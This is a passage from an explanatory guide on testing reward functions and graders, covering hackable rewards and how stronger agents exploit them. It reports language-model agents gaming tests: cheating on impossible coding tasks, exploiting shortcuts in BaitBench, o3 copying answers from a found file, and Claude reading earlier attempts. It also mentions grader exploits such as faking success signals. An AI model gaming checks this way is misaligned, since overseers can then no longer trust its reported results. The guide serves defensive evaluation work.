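VerifierBench scores measure agreement with graders that remained after the audit, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these graders may still contain mistakes. They also chose the 16 graders to explain failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each mistake is.

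### A working order for a new task

The team can test a new grader by running a few known solutions before any agent attempts the task:

| Run | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The grader is broken, or the task no longer works |
| Empty attempt | Fail | The grader gives credit for doing nothing |
| Valid alternatives | Pass | The grader demands something the instructions don't |
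| Near misses | Fail | The grader doesn't check part of the task |
| Known exploits | Fail | An agent can pass without doing the task |

The reference solution and the empty attempt come first because they are quick and catch the worst faults. A grader that rejects everything correctly rejects the empty attempt, the near misses and the exploits, so those results mean nothing until the reference solution has passed. A grader that accepts everything correctly passes the reference solution and all the alternatives, but it also passes the empty attempt, which should fail.

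Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The reference solution sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the middle two if the length is even. It passes the tests, and an empty function fails them. A valid alternative uses decimals and returns 3.0 where the reference returns 3. If this alternative fails, the tests are comparing text and should compare numbers. A nearly correct solution returns the higher of the two middle numbers instead of their average. If it passes, the tests need a list of even length whose middle numbers differ.

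The alternatives should come from people who have not seen the tests, for the reason given earlier. They should vary whatever the instructions leave open. For written answers, that includes length, because the medical rubrics discussed earlier tended to favour longer ones.

The team should try general exploits for getting a pass without doing the work, such as interfering with the grader or faking a sign of success. NIST, the US standards institute, says that scoring has to capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model. These attempts are safest in an isolated copy of the environment.

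All the other runs should also start from a clean copy. Otherwise an empty attempt might pass because the reference solution's files are still there. Anthropic saw a related problem in its tests, where Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts. If a grader uses a language model or depends on timing, the team should run each solution several times, because a single correct verdict could be luck.

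When all the verdicts are correct, the team can let the policy attempt the task. If the policy fails, someone should read several of the failed attempts before attributing the failure to the learner. If one is valid, the team should add it to the alternatives and fix the grader. If the policy passes, a reviewer should compare its solution with the reference, without knowing which is which. If the policy's solution is clearly worse, it shows what the grader has missed, and the team can keep it as a new near miss.

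The team should save all these solutions and rerun them after every change to the grader. In the median task, suppose someone changes the grader to accept any answer within 0.5 of the correct one so that the alternative passes. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the median is 2.5 and the near miss returns 3, so that wrong answer now passes too.

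## What a passed check can miss and which tests to add

A grader can judge every saved solution correctly and still have an exploit that nobody has tried. Any specified reward can have the same problem. Checking that the reward ranks the expert and the policy correctly tests only two behaviours, and the exploit may be a third, like the pit that the undertrained gridworld agent had not yet found.

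### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* states its definition of a hackable reward, mentioned earlier, for any pair of rewards. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under another reward in the same environment. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

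J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. Suppose the expert does better than another policy under a "true" reward that expresses the intended behaviour, but the specified reward scores that policy higher. This one pair is enough to prove that the specified reward is hackable with respect to the true reward. A tie under either reward is not enough, because both rankings must be strict. A correctly ranked pair does not prove hackability either, but other pairs still could.

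The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the specified reward gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If it gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but 0 for the kitchen, it never reverses the true order of any two of the eight possible choices of rooms. Omitting the kitchen can produce a tie, but the kitchen's reward is too small to cause a reversal.

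The same specified reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The specified reward averages 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second, but the true reward averages 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

The paper proves that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a linear function of a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Unless one return is constant or both increase fastest in the same direction, some small change in visit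 counts raises one and lowers the other, and stochastic policies can vary gradually enough to make that change. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not help, because their visit counts can still vary in every direction.

The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies. For most finite sets, the paper proves that any reward has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so a set containing only the expert and the policy never meets the condition. If both rewards score these two differently, they rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for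 such a pair, an optimised policy and a reference policy. A passed expert check offers similar reassurance, but it no longer applies once training produces a different policy.

Hackability alone is not a good reason to reject a reward, since almost every practical reward is hackable. The definition also counts harmless cases, because a policy with a low specified reward and a high true reward is enough to make a reward hackable, even if no learner would ever find that policy. The paper's example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The team needs to know whether its learner will reach an exploit.

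### What happened as agents grew stronger

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. Two were the motorway traffic and the Atari game Riverraid described earlier. In the third, the agent sets the level of social distancing during a pandemic, and in the fourth, it chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The researchers mainly varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training in Riverraid, more precise control of the cars, and more infection testing in the pandemic. More precise control left the specified reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

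In the pandemic simulation, the specified reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed much strain. This kept both illness and restrictions low on average, but the public might not have accepted restrictions so early. For the diabetic patient, larger networks reduced the health risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took cost as the true reward, though a patient who could easily afford insulin might disagree.

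The true reward fell suddenly in four of the nine cases as the networks grew. It can fall even when it matches the specified reward well overall. The two rewards were positively correlated across runs in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, including some in which the true reward fell.

Those agents were small networks trained from scratch. Studies of language models give a less consistent picture:

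- Beigi and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed incomplete coding tests 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time.
- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes on medical questions with a weak grader. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that a reference panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.
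- Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave coding agents tests that contradicted the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.
- Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much better programs did on tests the agent could see than on hidden tests of the same features in combination. Weaker models had larger gaps. However, a program may fail the hidden tests because its author lacked the skill to make the parts work together, so the gap measures more than gaming.

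### BaitBench

The most direct evidence on current kinds of agents comes from August 2026. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven language-model agents to build prediction models from synthetic data. Each agent could score its work on a public test set, but not on a hidden one. The public set contained a shortcut that the hidden set did not:

- In the entity task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, whose values are all shifted by the same random amount. The public set contains entities from the training data, so an agent can look up their averages. The hidden set contains only new entities.
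- In the duplicate task, each public test row has near copies in the training data with the same answer.
- In the no-signal task, the answers are coin flips, so an honest model can beat 50% only by luck.

The first two tasks also contain a real pattern that an honest model can learn. Each agent attempted 180 runs, covering three tasks, three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions, with ten repeats of each combination. One set of instructions asked only for the best score, and the other added a rule against such shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution gamed the reward:

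| Agent | Gaming without the rule | Gaming with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The column with the rule is better evidence of gaming. Without the rule, nobody had told the agents that the hidden set would contain new entities, and averaging an entity's past values is a sensible way to predict its next value.

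Reward gaming shows no clear trend with capability. The stronger Claude model gamed the reward more often than the weaker one, while the stronger Gemini model did so slightly less often, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Kimi K2.5 looks the most honest, but 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments, and it gamed the reward in 46.8% of the other 79.

The rates also varied by task, from 82.5% on the entity task to 16.3% on the no-signal task, and the same agent sometimes gamed one run but not another with the same structure. A few clean runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent won't game the reward. If an agent games the reward in 37.8% of runs, as GPT-5.4 did with the rule, five runs will all be clean about 9% of the time (0.622⁵). If it uses an exploit once in a hundred runs, fifty runs will all be clean about 60% of the time.

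A more capable model can cheat more often, because it finds exploits that a weaker one misses, or less often, because it can do more tasks honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents playing Wordle could cheat by finding a file with the answer. They cheated less when the file was harder to find. Two models cheated in every run when it was in plain view but never when it was hidden, though a model better at searching might have found it.

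A model's training also affects how often it exploits its tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited its tasks in 13.9% of runs, and the other did so in 0.6%.

The team therefore has to repeat the expert check after further training, and also after giving the learner a larger network, finer control or better sensors, or giving a language model more tools or attempts. The team can also score each new policy with the following tests.

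### Score deliberately bad runs

A run doesn't have to be good to be useful. Besides the parked car and the car that crashes halfway, Knox and colleagues estimated the return for a successful trip:

| Published reward for | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, learning from human driving first | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, separate planner for movements | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
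| CARLA, camera-based city driving | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| CARLA, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Car-racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The crash figure for LeTS-Drive follows from the reward formula and agrees with the rest of the calculation. The appendix instead gives −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty.

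All nine rewards score the successful trip highest, so a check that only compared a good driver with a policy that crashes would pass them all. Adding the parked car to the comparison exposes the fault in the first seven, although crashing matters less in a racing game. The estimates assume typical speeds and distances and use no discount, but many of the margins are too large for those details to matter. For example, under CARLA's original reward, the car earns about 500 points for distance before the crash and loses about 2 for the crash.

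The other two rewards rank the three trips correctly but tolerate far too much risk. Suppose a fraction p of trips across the intersection succeed and the rest end in a crash. The average return equals that of the parked car when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. For LeTS-Drive, the limit is about one in 26. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this reward would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

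This calculation also shows how large a penalty needs to be. If a car earns 1 point per metre, loses P points per collision and drives an average of d metres between collisions, it averages d − P points per collision. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can average 500 kilometres between collisions needs a penalty of 500,000, not 100. With a penalty that large, an untrained car may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training from a better policy, or starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to the correct value.

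Useful bad runs include ones where the agent does nothing, quits early or repeats a step that earns points. The blind driving policies and the attack cases for graders serve the same purpose. If a trained agent does something suspicious, the team can edit the run to remove only that behaviour and score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

### Compare the reward's ranking with a person's

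With more than a few runs, the team can measure how well the reward's ranking agrees with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for this:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

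The paper's example uses a successful trip worth 10, a parked car worth 0, a crash worth −50, and a driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. That driver averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks the risky driver above the parked car, while a person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. An expert check on a single pair can only give 1 or −1, unless there is a tie.

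The runs need to show different kinds of behaviour. The paper used runs from partly trained agents that had learned from different rewards, and suggests human demonstrations as another source. In its test on a small grid where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 runs closely matched those from 1,200. A more complicated task may need more runs.

In the paper's user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience repeatedly chose between two rewards for this grid. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients, which they reported took less mental effort. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study did not include the work of ranking the runs or the mistakes a person might make while ranking them.

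A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had people adjust rewards themselves for a landing task. Agents trained on rewards adjusted with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% without it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study also assumed that the features people could weight were enough to express the goal.

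A fairly high coefficient can hide a serious exploit, because every pair of runs counts equally. Suppose the reward ranks 11 ordinary runs as a person would, but puts first an exploit that the person would put last. Of the 66 pairs, 55 agree and 11 conflict, so the coefficient is (55 − 11)/66 = 0.67. Training favours the behaviour that the reward ranks highest, which here is the exploit. If the exploit is not among the runs, the coefficient is 1. The team should watch the highest-ranked runs whatever the coefficient.

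### Train an agent to find exploits

Hand-written bad runs only cover exploits that people have thought of. To find others, the team can train a separate agent to maximise the score, with no penalty for departing from the expert's behaviour. This agent should explore more and train for longer than the planned policy, and have a larger network if possible. The team then watches its best runs and compares their scores with the highest score possible when doing the task as intended.

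Searching for reward flaws by training agents takes a lot of compute, and repairing the reward after each discovery can overfit it to one learning algorithm. When Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards, all eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. Such a reward may fail with a different algorithm or longer training, so the team running the check should search with more than one algorithm.

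A language model's instructions can greatly change how often it cheats. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of one set of impossible coding tasks when they told it to pass all the tests, but on 1% when they told it to stop and point out faulty tests. An agent looking for exploits should get the first kind of instruction. It should also have plenty of time, since the worst gaps in SpecBench persisted, and often grew, as agents kept revising their programs.

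The final score may not reveal an exploit. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to find certain identifiers in a large log file, which takes about eight steps without cheating. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. The grader marked the output as correct because it matched an honest agent's. Thaman caught the shortcut by recording which files the agent read.

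A search that finds no exploits is reassuring only if it was good enough to find them. The team can test this by planting an exploit, as BaitBench does, and seeing whether the agent finds it. If the agent misses an easy one, it has probably missed others.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gaming automatically, by measuring how much a policy's choices differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of their three detectors did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. A policy that has improved without gaming also differs from the trusted one, so a large difference is a reason to watch the runs but doesn't prove gaming.

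### Tasks that no expert can do

When nobody can demonstrate a task, the team can still test the reward if it has two runs and knows for certain which is better. For example, the team can change the policy's best run so that it narrowly fails, such as by deleting a necessary part of a program, and check that the score drops. This test doesn't show how the reward would rank a better solution that nobody has seen.

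The team can also build a task with a known honest score, like BaitBench's coin flips. In ImpossibleBench, the honest score is zero. For the tasks taken from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues checked this by running the original human fix and an empty attempt against the altered tests, and removed any task that either one passed. Such tasks show whether an agent will cheat when honest work can't succeed, but not whether the reward ranks good solutions correctly.

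**Easier versions** of a task let experts provide demonstrations when the full task is too hard for them. People who can't write a large program may be able to write a small one, and its score will reveal broken grading code and obvious misorderings. It can't show that the reward still works at full size. In SpecBench, each task has a reference program that passes every test. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference program was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. Thaman similarly found that models that almost never exploited the standard tasks exploited harder variants more often.

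**Partial demonstrations** cover the part of a task that people can do. If an expert can complete the first three of ten stages, the team can compare the expert's and the policy's scores for those stages. Both runs should end the third stage in equally useful positions, because a policy might give up points early to earn more later. The comparison can reveal a fault in how the reward scores the first three stages, but not in how it scores the other seven.

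**Formal checkers** can replace the expert in judging whether an answer is correct. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof, so it can score a proof that no person could have written. It can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a carelessly written statement may be true for the wrong reason. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

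People can look for such faults by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and trying it on cases where they know the answer. They should also find an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Outside mathematics, writing the statement is often the hardest part. A checker could prove that a car's planned path never leaves its lane, but a rule against leaving the lane would still be wrong when a van is blocking the way.
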